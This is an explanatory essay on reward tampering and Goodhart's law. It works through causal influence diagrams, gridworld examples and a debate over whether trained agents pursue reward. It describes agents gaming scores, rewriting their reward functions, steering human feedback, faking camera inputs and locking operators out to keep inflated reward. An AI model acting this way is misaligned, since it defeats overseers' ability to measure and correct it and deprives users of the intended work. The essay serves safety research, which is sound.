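# Reward tampering and Goodhart's law: comparing the causal classification of tampering with the four Goodhart categories

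## Background: rewards, proxies and two ways to sort their failures

Reward tampering occurs when an AI system raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Goodhart's law is the observation, first made about monetary policy, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone uses it as a target. Both ideas concern systems that score well while doing the wrong thing, and for each, researchers have classified the ways this can happen. They developed the two classifications separately, and it is not obvious how the two relate.

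### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run of many steps, called an episode. In chess the states are board positions and the actions are moves. The reward is zero until the game ends, when the agent receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The method is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent how to win, so it can find strategies that no person had thought of. However, some of those strategies earn reward in ways that no person wanted.

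The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) and a reward function R(s). The transition function gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The agent's problem is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of R(S₁) + R(S₂) + … + R(Sₘ) over an episode of m steps. R is part of the definition of the problem, so the agent's actions can change the state but not R.

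Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example throughout. It is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time, and it contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent can push the objects about, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. At time t its reward is

R_t = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

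With two diamonds and one rock in the goal area, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and pushing the rock out raises that to 2. Rewards add up over time, so the agent does best to bring the diamonds early and leave the rocks where they are. In this plain version, the agent can raise its reward only by doing the task, so nothing can go wrong with the reward.

### Intended and observed reward

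Outside the formal model, something has to compute the reward, such as a program, a sensor, a learned model or a person pressing a button. The observed reward, which the agent receives, can therefore differ from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer wants done. The implemented reward function is the program or learned model that turns information about the world into observed reward. The reward process consists of this function, its inputs, and the feedback that trains or updates it. If a camera and a counting program produced the reward in the rocks-and-diamonds world, observed and intended reward would agree only as long as the camera had a true view of the goal area and the program counted correctly.

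In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized the difference between true and observed reward. They write the true (intended) reward in state s as Ṙ(s) and add a corruption function C, so that the observed reward is R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns any true reward in the shower into the maximum, 1, and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works.

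They also proved that an agent cannot, in general, work out the true reward from the observed one. For every pair of true reward function Ṙ and corruption, there is another pair in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption undoes the flip, so both pairs produce the same observations. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, then every agent's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible agent. A robot therefore has no more reason to treat its shower reward as corrupt than its reward for baking cakes. To tell which rewards are corrupt, it needs information besides the reward signal, such as which states the designers have made safe.

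In toy worlds, researchers can write down both the reward and what the designers want, and measure the gap between them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each grid a reward function R that the agent receives and a hidden performance function R* that represents what the designers want. In one grid, a tile on the way to the goal carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present, and the agent is supposed to behave the same way in either case. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these grids into text for language models. On the supervisor grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 in hidden reward, out of roughly 40 possible on each. The prompts left out the aim of the task, so the numbers are better evidence that the two rewards diverge than that the model set out to exploit anything. In real applications,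 R* is not written down; as Leike and colleagues point out, it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants to see.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

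In writing on AI, the law has come to be about optimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as the tendency of optimisation to amplify slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, the robot's success is proportional to the bleach it uses, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot may then pour the bleach down the drain. A weak optimiser might never find this strategy, in which case bleach use would remain a decent measure of cleaning.

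In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish a goal G, which is what the optimiser wants, from a measure M, the proxy it uses instead. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the two to collapse. They acknowledge that this definition is broader than what Goodhart discussed. For an agent trained by reward, G can most naturally be read as the designer's intended reward and M as the observed reward.

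### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

An agent can get unintended reward in two ways. Reward gaming exploits a flaw in the reward process without changing that process, while reward tampering inappropriately influences the process itself.

The standard example of gaming is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a game in which players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for making progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its loop to their reappearance. The game's scoring code worked as written, and the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players despite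 catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

One example of tampering is an agent that edits its own score. Super Mario World contains bugs that let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score without playing any better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned reward functions, uses this example but calls the cases of tampering known at the time "somewhat contrived".

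The rocks-and-diamonds world can illustrate both failures. Suppose the programmer forgets to subtract the rocks and rewards every object in the goal area. An agent that pushes rocks in is gaming a bad formula. Now suppose the formula is right, but the agent can reach the computer that holds it. If the agent changes the program so that rocks count as diamonds, it is tampering. In both cases the goal area would be full of rocks and the observed reward would be high, so one has to check whether the reward process is still the one the designer set up to tell them apart. Everitt and Hutter describe a tampering agent as changing its objective to match reality, instead of influencing reality to match its objective as an agent normally does.

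The distinction matters in practice because gaming and tampering need different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* treats gaming as solvable in principle by making the reward function more accurate. Greater accuracy does little to stop an agent that bypasses or overwrites the function, so for tampering the paper focuses on the security of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

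The line between gaming and tampering is less clear than the two examples suggest. An agent might arrange its surroundings so that a learned reward function scores them wrongly, and the 2018 agenda classifies such specially crafted inputs as gaming. Everitt and Hutter count it as tampering when an agent glues a picture in front of its camera. The agent doesn't alter the program in either case. The classification depends on whether the agent has merely found a scene that the function scores wrongly or has changed how the function's inputs relate to the world, which could be hard to tell if the scene is odd enough.

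### How the vocabulary developed

Wireheading, the oldest of the terms, means stimulating the brain's reward centre directly. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) describes the corresponding problem in machines as one of keeping the reward function intact.

Two years earlier, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* had given the idea a precise model, the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's inputs, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. Since the reward arrives as part of the observation, a reinforcement learner can set it to the maximum, 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the reward it expects from leaving the box alone if the box exists.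 Using the box is worth more than P, and not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds. Of the four kinds of ideal agent they examined, only the one built to seek knowledge had no lasting use for the box.

"Reward hacking" had already appeared in Marcus Hutter's work as another name for wireheading when Amodei and colleagues gave it a much broader sense in 2016, covering any solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. Their six sources of reward hacking included Goodhart's law, with the bleach as its example, and the physical embedding of the reward. Because the reward has to be computed somewhere, an agent could tamper with it, for instance by interfering with the sensor that counts the score in a board game. The first influential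 list therefore treated Goodhart's law and tampering as separate sources of reward hacking.

In 2017 Everitt and colleagues proposed "reward corruption" as a unifying term for cases where the observed reward departs from the true one, including the CoastRunners boat, the robot in the shower and the wireheading agent. Their formalism does not represent how the departure came about. The terms Leike and colleagues used that year were not much more precise about this. They applied "reward gaming" to agents that "introduce or exploit errors in the reward function", but introducing an error would now count as tampering.

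The terms separated over the next two years. In June 2018, Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* still described an agent that short-circuits its reward signal as "a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law". That November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* divided reward hacking into gaming and tampering, and Everitt and Hutter's 2019 paper was entirely about tampering. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define that related term as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

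### Two classifications and an open question

Everitt and Hutter sort tampering by whether the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback used to train that function, or the function's input. They draw each case as a causal influence diagram, a graph of what can affect what. An opportunity to tamper appears in the diagram as a path that a redesign can remove.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by how the link between goal and measure breaks. Their four categories are regressional (selection picks up noise), extremal (selection leads to unfamiliar conditions), causal (an intervention breaks the link) and adversarial (another agent with different goals breaks it).

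There are at least three possible views of whether the causal classification of tampering fits inside the Goodhart categories. Tampering may simply be a Goodhart failure, as the 2018 remark about short-circuited rewards implies. On this view, the observed reward is a proxy, and its connection with the intended reward breaks down when the agent optimises it. Tampering may also be a separate phenomenon with a similar outcome, which is how the 2016 list reads. That would explain why a more accurate reward function does so little to prevent it. Or the Goodhart categories may assume that the measure is fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant define the measure as a function M(s) that assigns one number to each state of the world, and an agent that reprograms the rock counter replaces that function with another.

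## Drawing the reward process as a causal diagram

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward function R is fixed, so the model cannot represent an agent that reprograms its rock counter. A causal influence diagram gives the rock counter its own node. We can then check whether the agent's actions can affect that node, and whether the agent could gain anything by changing it.

### Nodes and arrows

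The diagrams have three kinds of node. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, round chance nodes stand for events in the world, and diamond-shaped utility nodes stand for the quantities whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. In reinforcement learning, these quantities are the rewards. Arrows may not form a loop, so a quantity that changes over time needs a separate node for each step.

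A solid arrow into a chance or utility node represents a possible direct effect. The probability distribution P(X | Pa_X) describes how such a node X depends on its parents Pa_X, the nodes with arrows into it. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the earlier node when it chooses. The agent's policy π(A | Pa_A) can depend only on these values.

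A modeller who leaves out the arrow from X to Y assumes that X does not directly affect Y. This is a stronger assumption than drawing the arrow, which only allows that X might directly affect Y.

### A three-step decision process

The diagram shows the rocks-and-diamonds world over an episode of three steps. The chance nodes S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the positions of the agent and the objects, the utility nodes R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards, and the decision nodes A₁ and A₂ are the moves. Solid arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂, and from S₂ and A₂ to S₃, because the new positions depend on the old ones and on the agent's move. Each state also has a solid arrow to the reward of the same step, and dotted arrows run from S₁ to A₁ and from S₂ to A₂. A third move would come too late to affect any reward, so the diagram omits it. Everitt and Hutter chose three steps because the diagram stays readable and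 still shows how effects carry over from one step to the next.

The first move can affect the second reward only by moving objects, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. Every other path from A₁ to a reward also passes through S₂. This shows in graphical form the earlier observation that nothing can go wrong with the reward in the plain game.

### Adding the reward process

Adding a node Θ_t, the reward parameter, allows the reward function to change. This node holds the settings that determine the implemented reward function at step t. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, these could be the program's weights for diamonds and rocks. A second node, Θ*, holds the settings of the intended reward function. Everitt and Hutter write the observed reward as R(S_t; Θ_t) and the intended reward as R(S_t; Θ*), so the two rewards differ whenever the settings differ in a way that matters for the current state.

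Feedback and inputs can have nodes too. D_t is the user's feedback. If the reward function's input comes from a camera, O_t is the picture it receives, and Ω_t is the observation function, which maps states of the world to pictures. Here is one way to connect all the nodes.

| Node | What it stands for | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| S_{t+1} | state of the world | S_t, A_t |
| D_{t+1} | user's feedback | Θ*, S_t, A_t |
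| Θ_{t+1} | settings of the implemented reward function | Θ_t, D_{t+1}, S_t, A_t |
| Ω_{t+1} | observation function | Ω_t, S_t, A_t |
| O_t | input to the reward function | S_t, Ω_t |
| R_t | observed reward | O_t, Θ_t |

The designer wants the agent to raise its reward along A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, but paths from A₁ to R₂ now also run through D₂, Θ₂ and Ω₂, and these correspond to the three types of tampering. The modeller chooses the labels in the middle column, and the mathematics would be the same if Θ₂ stood for the position of a rock.

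### When influencing a node can pay

Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal for an agent only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward, meaning a path whose arrows all point towards the reward. The agent must be able to affect X through its decisions, and it gains from doing so only if X in turn affects a reward.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The choice of post, D, affects clicks, U, both directly and through the user's opinions, O. The designers want posts that suit the user, and don't want the system to polarise people to make their clicks easier to predict. Because O lies on the path D → O → U, the diagram does not rule this out.

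Their formal definition uses a thought experiment. Let U_{X_d} be the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some alternative decision d, while the agent's decision otherwise had its usual effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D],

where pa_D is what the agent observes before deciding. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a polarising post always polarises the user and an ordinary post never does. A polarised user clicks with probability 0.6 and any other user with probability 0.3, whichever post is on the screen. The best choice is the polarising post, which earns 0.6 clicks on average. Now keep that post on the screen, but give the user the opinions that an ordinary post would have left behind. The expected number of clicks falls to 0.3, so the system has an incentive to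 control the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision D admits such an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node. If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value under every decision. If no path leads from X to a utility node, then changing X doesn't affect the utility. In either case the two sides of the inequality are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, they show how to choose probabilities that create the incentive.

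The criterion also suggests how to fix the recommender. The designers could reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. O would then have no arrow to the reward, so the recommender would lose its incentive to shift opinions but still have an incentive to find posts with many predicted clicks. For this to work, the model's predictions must not reflect how earlier posts changed the user.

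A variable can strongly affect the reward without giving the agent a control incentive. The recommender would get more reward if it could choose the user's original opinions, but those were formed before it acted. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) restricts control incentives to variables the agent can influence, because an incentive is supposed to help predict what the agent does.

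The theorem covers only one decision, but the three-step process has two. To apply the theorem, one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, or fix the agent's policy for later steps and draw those steps as chance nodes.

### Influence that only improves information

If X's only paths to the reward pass through the agent's later actions, X affects the reward only through what the agent learns from it. The agent's only possible incentive is then to make X more informative.

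Suppose a user wants either diamonds or rocks, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. H is the user's wish, and X is the user's answer to a question. The agent's first action, A₁, influences the answer. Its second, A₂, is to fetch one kind of object, and its reward, R, is 1 if the object is what the user wants and 0 otherwise. The arrows are A₁ → X → A₂ → R, together with H → X and H → R. The agent learns H and gets a reward of 1 if it asks politely, but if it pressures the user into answering "diamonds", it learns nothing and gets ½ on average, so it has no reason to do so.

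We now compute the reward from the answer instead of the wish, which replaces H → R with X → R, and put the rocks out of reach. The polite agent earns 1 when the answer is "diamonds" and 0 when it is "rocks", or ½ on average. The agent that forces the answer "diamonds" always earns 1. With the original arrows and the rocks still out of reach, forcing the answer would have earned no more than ½, so manipulation increases the reward here because of the direct arrow from the answer to the reward.

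*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* draws the same contrast with a step count that serves only as information. Fixing the count at a constant value has no benefit, but choosing how it responds to its causes can be useful, because a better counter would give the decision-maker more information.

An incentive for information can be welcome, since it leads the agent to find out what the user wants. But Everitt and Hutter point out that it might also lead the agent to forcefully interrogate the user.

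Some information links are irrelevant and can be cut before one looks for paths. The link from X to a decision D is irrelevant if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D. The symbol ⊥ here stands for d-separation, a property of the graph which guarantees that X carries no further information about those utilities once one knows D and the agent's other observations. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for a single decision, no test based on the graph alone can find more irrelevant links than this one.

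In the plain three-step process, a link from S₁ to A₂ would be irrelevant, because S₂ already contains everything that matters for the last reward. But if the agent does not know the reward function, the first state and its reward are evidence about how the function works, so a good second action depends on both.

### What a diagram can rule out

If no directed path runs from a decision through X to a reward, the agent has no reason to control X, whatever the probabilities. But a path does not guarantee an incentive. If polarised users in the recommender example clicked with probability 0.3, like everyone else, the arrows could stay the same but the incentive would disappear. Everitt and Hutter mention a similar exception for tampering. If the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the path exists.

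The graph does not show how large an incentive is. An agent could gain a little by tampering and much more by spending the same time on the task. In analysing incentives to weaken human oversight, Clark (2026) likewise accepts in *The Veto Variable* that a prediction requires knowing an incentive's size as well as its direction.

A conclusion that an incentive is absent is also only as reliable as the diagram's arrows. Suppose a modeller removes every path from Θ₂ to the reward but forgets that other people can inspect the agent's reward function. The agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate, and benefit from how they treat it. The diagram omits this incentive because it lacks an arrow from Θ₂ to S₃. Everitt and Hutter give this possibility as a reason to state explicitly that the reward function does not affect the world directly.

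An agent can also affect something it has no incentive to affect. A delivery robot that always takes the shortest route may wear out the carpet, even though the carpet's condition doesn't affect its reward. The definition of an incentive deliberately excludes such side effects.

### From incentives to trained agents

An incentive is a property of an objective and an environment, and a trained agent may not act on it. Everitt and Hutter defend studying incentives as a guide to behaviour in the limit of increasing capability, but they acknowledge that in practice behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed. In most of their diagrams, they also assume that the agent understands the structure of its environment, including the paths through the reward process.

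Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would find and use those paths. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to signal that they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them. The hypothesis that the state of the world matters and the hypothesis that only the signal matters predict the same rewards as long as the agent leaves the reward process alone. To test which is right, the agent has to interfere with that process, and if the interference works, the high reward supports the second hypothesis.

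The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates this with an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smile. Once the agent found that a photograph of a smile stuck to the camera also earns reward, it would protect the photograph from anyone who might remove it.

The argument needs six assumptions. Four concern the agent's reasoning: it forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would, it rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning, it has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that only the signal matters, and it can test that hypothesis without giving up much. The other two concern its power: an agent with enough actions available can probably achieve any feat that nobody can find a theoretical reason to rule out, and a sufficiently advanced agent would win a contest with weaker agents.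 The assumption about bias looks doubtful for an agent that has only ever played chess, because the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer is simulating one. It is more plausible for an agent that already has to model people, computers and cameras to do its job.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes that training would produce an agent that cares about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a trainer might press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to bin the rubbish, and those were probably about rubbish. If the robot later discovers how the button works, it has no trained habit of acting to get the button pressed. It even has a reason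 to avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would end up collecting less rubbish.

Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, this doesn't show that the agent will seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selection favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not generally make fitness their aim. Turner also thinks the theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy don't settle the matter, because they require more exploration than any real agent could survive.

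This answer is weaker when the reward is flawed. Even during training, the actions that earn the most reward are then not always the ones that best accomplish the task, so an agent that attends to the reward will outscore one that attends to the task. Some tasks are also hard to do well without attending to reward. For example, an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each, must work out what produces the score in each new game and then do more of that to succeed. It could apply the same strategy to its own reward process. An agent with this skill might still care about something other than reward, but the skill makes a path through the reward process easier to find.

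Whether an agent pursues reward also depends on its algorithm. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly according to the reward that followed and do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the question. Gwern's position is easiest to accept for planners. Unless its designers have it score plans in some other way, a planner predicts the reward of each available plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction, so it pursues reward by construction.

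Language models are a further complication because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. The 2022 essay did not analyse this case. Its author no longer argues that a system will not know about reward early enough in training for reward-seeking to develop, but he still expects ordinary training not to produce a reward optimiser.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) observes that the rival predictions share a justification, because an agent that pursues reward, one with a bundle of context-dependent habits, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but adds that the same considerations support several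 similar motivations. Good behaviour in training can't show which of these motivations a system has, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that they may lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use.

If the diagram shows a profitable path through the reward process, a planner that maximises predicted reward and knows its own situation will probably take it. For a policy-gradient agent, the path represents behaviour that training would reinforce if the agent ever stumbled on it. An agent that does not care about reward may have its own reasons to interfere. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Analysing that agent would require replacing the reward in the utility nodes with whatever the agent values, which might reveal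 a path missing from the original diagram.

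## Deciding which part of the reward process was tampered with

We classify a case of tampering by which node the agent changed on the causal path to its reward: the reward function's settings Θ, the user's feedback D, or the observation function Ω. But all three also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a user corrects the reward function, a person answers the agent's question, or a camera turns. So we also need a standard for when the agent's influence is inappropriate.

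### Changing the reward function

Reward function tampering means changing the implemented reward function or its output. The agent gets more reward through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, without having to move the rocks or diamonds.

In the gridworld that Everitt and Hutter use for this type, the weights in the reward formula are tiles on the board. The observed reward is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t · (rocks in the goal area).

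Each weight is +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on its tile. The intended settings are Θ_diamond = 1 and Θ_rock = −1. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, these settings give a reward of 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent flips the rock weight, the same board gives 1 + 2 = 3. An optimal standard agent therefore sets both weights to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes an environment based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where words on the board state the rules and the player can push them around. The board has more rocks than diamonds, so an agent gets the most observed reward by pushing the reward word so that rocks are rewarded, then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to do this. It earned more observed reward than an agent designed not to tamper,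 but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that triggered stimulation so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report describes a hypothetical program that administers a computer system and earns reward for the system's performance and integrity. The program detects that a variable in memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower the variable again.

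The rats and the program change the reward signal but not the function that computes it. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter distinguished changing the signal from changing the function because a changed signal affects only the current reward, whereas a changed function can keep producing reward. Their later definition covers both, since in either case the designer's function no longer determines the reward the agent receives.

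### Influencing the feedback

Designers who can't write down a good reward function often train one on people's judgements. In feedback tampering, the agent changes the reward function by influencing the human or other feedback that trains it. The path is A₁ → D₂ → Θ₂ → R₂. The training program may work as intended and still produce a bad reward function, because the agent has influenced the training data.

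In the gridworld for this type, the agent can get feedback from two people, an expert and a fool. The expert reports the weights that the user wants, while the fool approves of anything and so gives both diamonds and rocks a weight of 1. The agent can tamper with the feedback just by choosing whom to visit, without deceiving or threatening anyone.

Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that manages a city's water, traffic and public funding, and that residents train through a web page. The program finds that it can submit any number of preferences itself, and it soon approves all of its own actions, including approving them. In another of their examples, a robot can make paper clips more easily than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a leading question that will almost certainly get the answer "paper clips". The supervisor's answer is genuine, unlike the feedback the city's program forges,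 but it carries almost no information about what the supervisor wants.

### The expert and the fool in numbers

Everitt and Hutter work through a simplified version in which the agent's position doesn't matter. The user wants either diamonds or rocks, with equal probability. The episode has three states, and the agent acts twice. At the start, the expert truthfully tells the agent which object the user wants. Each time it acts, the agent can try for a diamond, gather a rock, ask the expert or ask the fool. Trying for a diamond succeeds with probability 0.25, and gathering a rock always succeeds. The fool in this version always answers "rock". The agent gets a reward of 1 if it has just gathered the object named in the most recent feedback, and 0 otherwise.

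Suppose the user wants diamonds. The expected rewards of two plans are:

| | Try for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then gather a rock |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward, step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed reward, step 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Observed reward, step 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total observed reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total intended reward | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that tries for diamonds receives no further feedback, so the expert's answer, "diamond", still applies and each attempt is worth 0.25. An agent that asks the fool earns nothing while it asks, but the fool's answer, "rock", replaces the expert's, and the agent is then certain to earn 1 by gathering a rock. No other plan earns more, so a standard agent will ask the fool, and the user, who wanted diamonds, will get nothing of value.

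The agent gets reward for the rock only because of the fool's answer. If we let the agent keep the rock but restore the feedback it would have had without the visit, its reward falls from 1 to 0. By the test for control incentives, the agent therefore has an incentive to control the feedback. The path is A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₃, because the state records whom the agent asked. The intended path also starts through the state of the world, so one has to follow a path all the way to the reward before classifying it.

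If the user had wanted rocks, the agent could have gathered two for a total reward of 2, and asking the fool would only have wasted a step. Tampering increases the agent's reward in this example because the user wants the object that is harder to get.

It also pays more in longer episodes. If each attempt to find a diamond succeeds with probability p and the episode has m steps, trying for diamonds earns p(m − 1) on average, and asking the fool at the start earns m − 2. The fool is the better choice whenever

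p < (m − 2)/(m − 1).

With three steps, the threshold is ½. With ten, it is 8/9, so the agent would ask the fool even if it found a diamond on four attempts out of five. The visit sets the agent back only once, and every rock it gathers afterwards counts.

### Falsifying the inputs

Input tampering changes how the reward function's inputs relate to the world, without changing the function's program or the feedback, so that the function scores false information. The causal path is A₁ → Ω₂ → O₂ → R₂.

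The reward function in this gridworld takes only the tiles near the agent as input, and it gives reward for diamonds that appear to be in the goal area. The agent can place a fake diamond over one of the tiles in view by stepping on a special tile. Everitt and Hutter compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view as the agent walks around. The agent gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

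The agent and the reward function use the same camera, so the agent would benefit from memorising the route before it covers the lens. Tampering is somewhat less attractive because the agent needs the information the camera provides. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could falsify that camera's image without losing its own view.

Virtual reality is a real example of input tampering, since people build increasingly realistic headsets partly to convince their own brains that they are somewhere more interesting. Everitt and Hutter also imagine a factory robot that puts up coloured tape until its neural-network reward function classifies all the boxes as being in the right place. They base this on an experiment in which tape on a stop sign made a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign, although it still looked like a stop sign to human drivers. *An Approach to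 Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also counts a falsified report and a hidden observation as input tampering, so the false input need not be a picture.

### When influence counts as tampering

Everitt and Hutter define tampering with the reward function in terms of "intended conditions", the conditions under which the user hopes the implemented reward function will match the intended one, or eventually come to match it. Typically, these include that the agent leaves the code alone and doesn't tamper with the feedback. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail. Formally, the conditions are a subset of all state-action pairs.

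Their 2021 gridworld, which has a user as well as the two weight tiles, shows why this rule is useful. The reward function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, and visiting the user sets both weights to their correct values. The intended conditions are that the agent doesn't step on the weight tiles and doesn't walk around the user to avoid them. An agent that visits the user therefore changes its reward function without tampering, while an agent that avoids the user tampers even though its reward function stays the same. If we only checked whether the reward function had changed, we would misclassify both cases.

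An agent tampers with the reward function's input if it pushes the relationship between that input and the task-relevant features of the world beyond its intended range of variation. Turning its head changes what the camera shows but would normally be within that range.

The restriction to features that matter for the task is meant for cases like the picture glued in front of the camera. The camera still works in the sense that it shows whatever is in front of it, but its image no longer depends on where the diamonds are. We can check this by asking whether the image would change if somebody removed a real diamond from the goal area.

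A self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver is harder to classify. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. This looks like gaming because the bug already existed. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter listed it as an error in the observation function. In the later versions, it is an example of input tampering. The rule about the intended range supports the change, because once the car triggers the bug, the receiver's reading no longer depends on where the car is.

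Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for seeing no dirt and points its camera at a clean part of the floor. The camera still works, and Everitt and Hutter called such observations misleading rather than corrupted. Whether this is tampering depends on what the designer intended. If the designer was relying on the camera to sweep the whole room, the robot is tampering, because it has pushed its input beyond the intended range. But if the robot was meant to be free to point its camera anywhere, it is gaming a reward function that penalises only visible dirt.

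The robot behaves identically in both versions of this story, so its behaviour alone can't determine the classification. Everitt and Hutter accept a similar consequence for reward function tampering, which can't be identified in a standard Markov decision process. Someone first has to say which part of the environment is the reward function and what the intended conditions are. An investigator could therefore invent a condition afterwards to get the verdict they want. A classification is more convincing if the designers wrote down their conditions before the agent ran.

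In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) try to define wireheading without intended conditions. They call an agent that can affect its own internal parts vulnerable to wireheading if its policies differ from those of an agent that can affect only the outside world. However, they admit that this definition may also include desirable behaviour, such as an agent improving how it collects data. Excluding such improvements requires asking what the designer would have wanted, which the intended conditions are meant to capture.

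### Where input tampering overlaps with gaming

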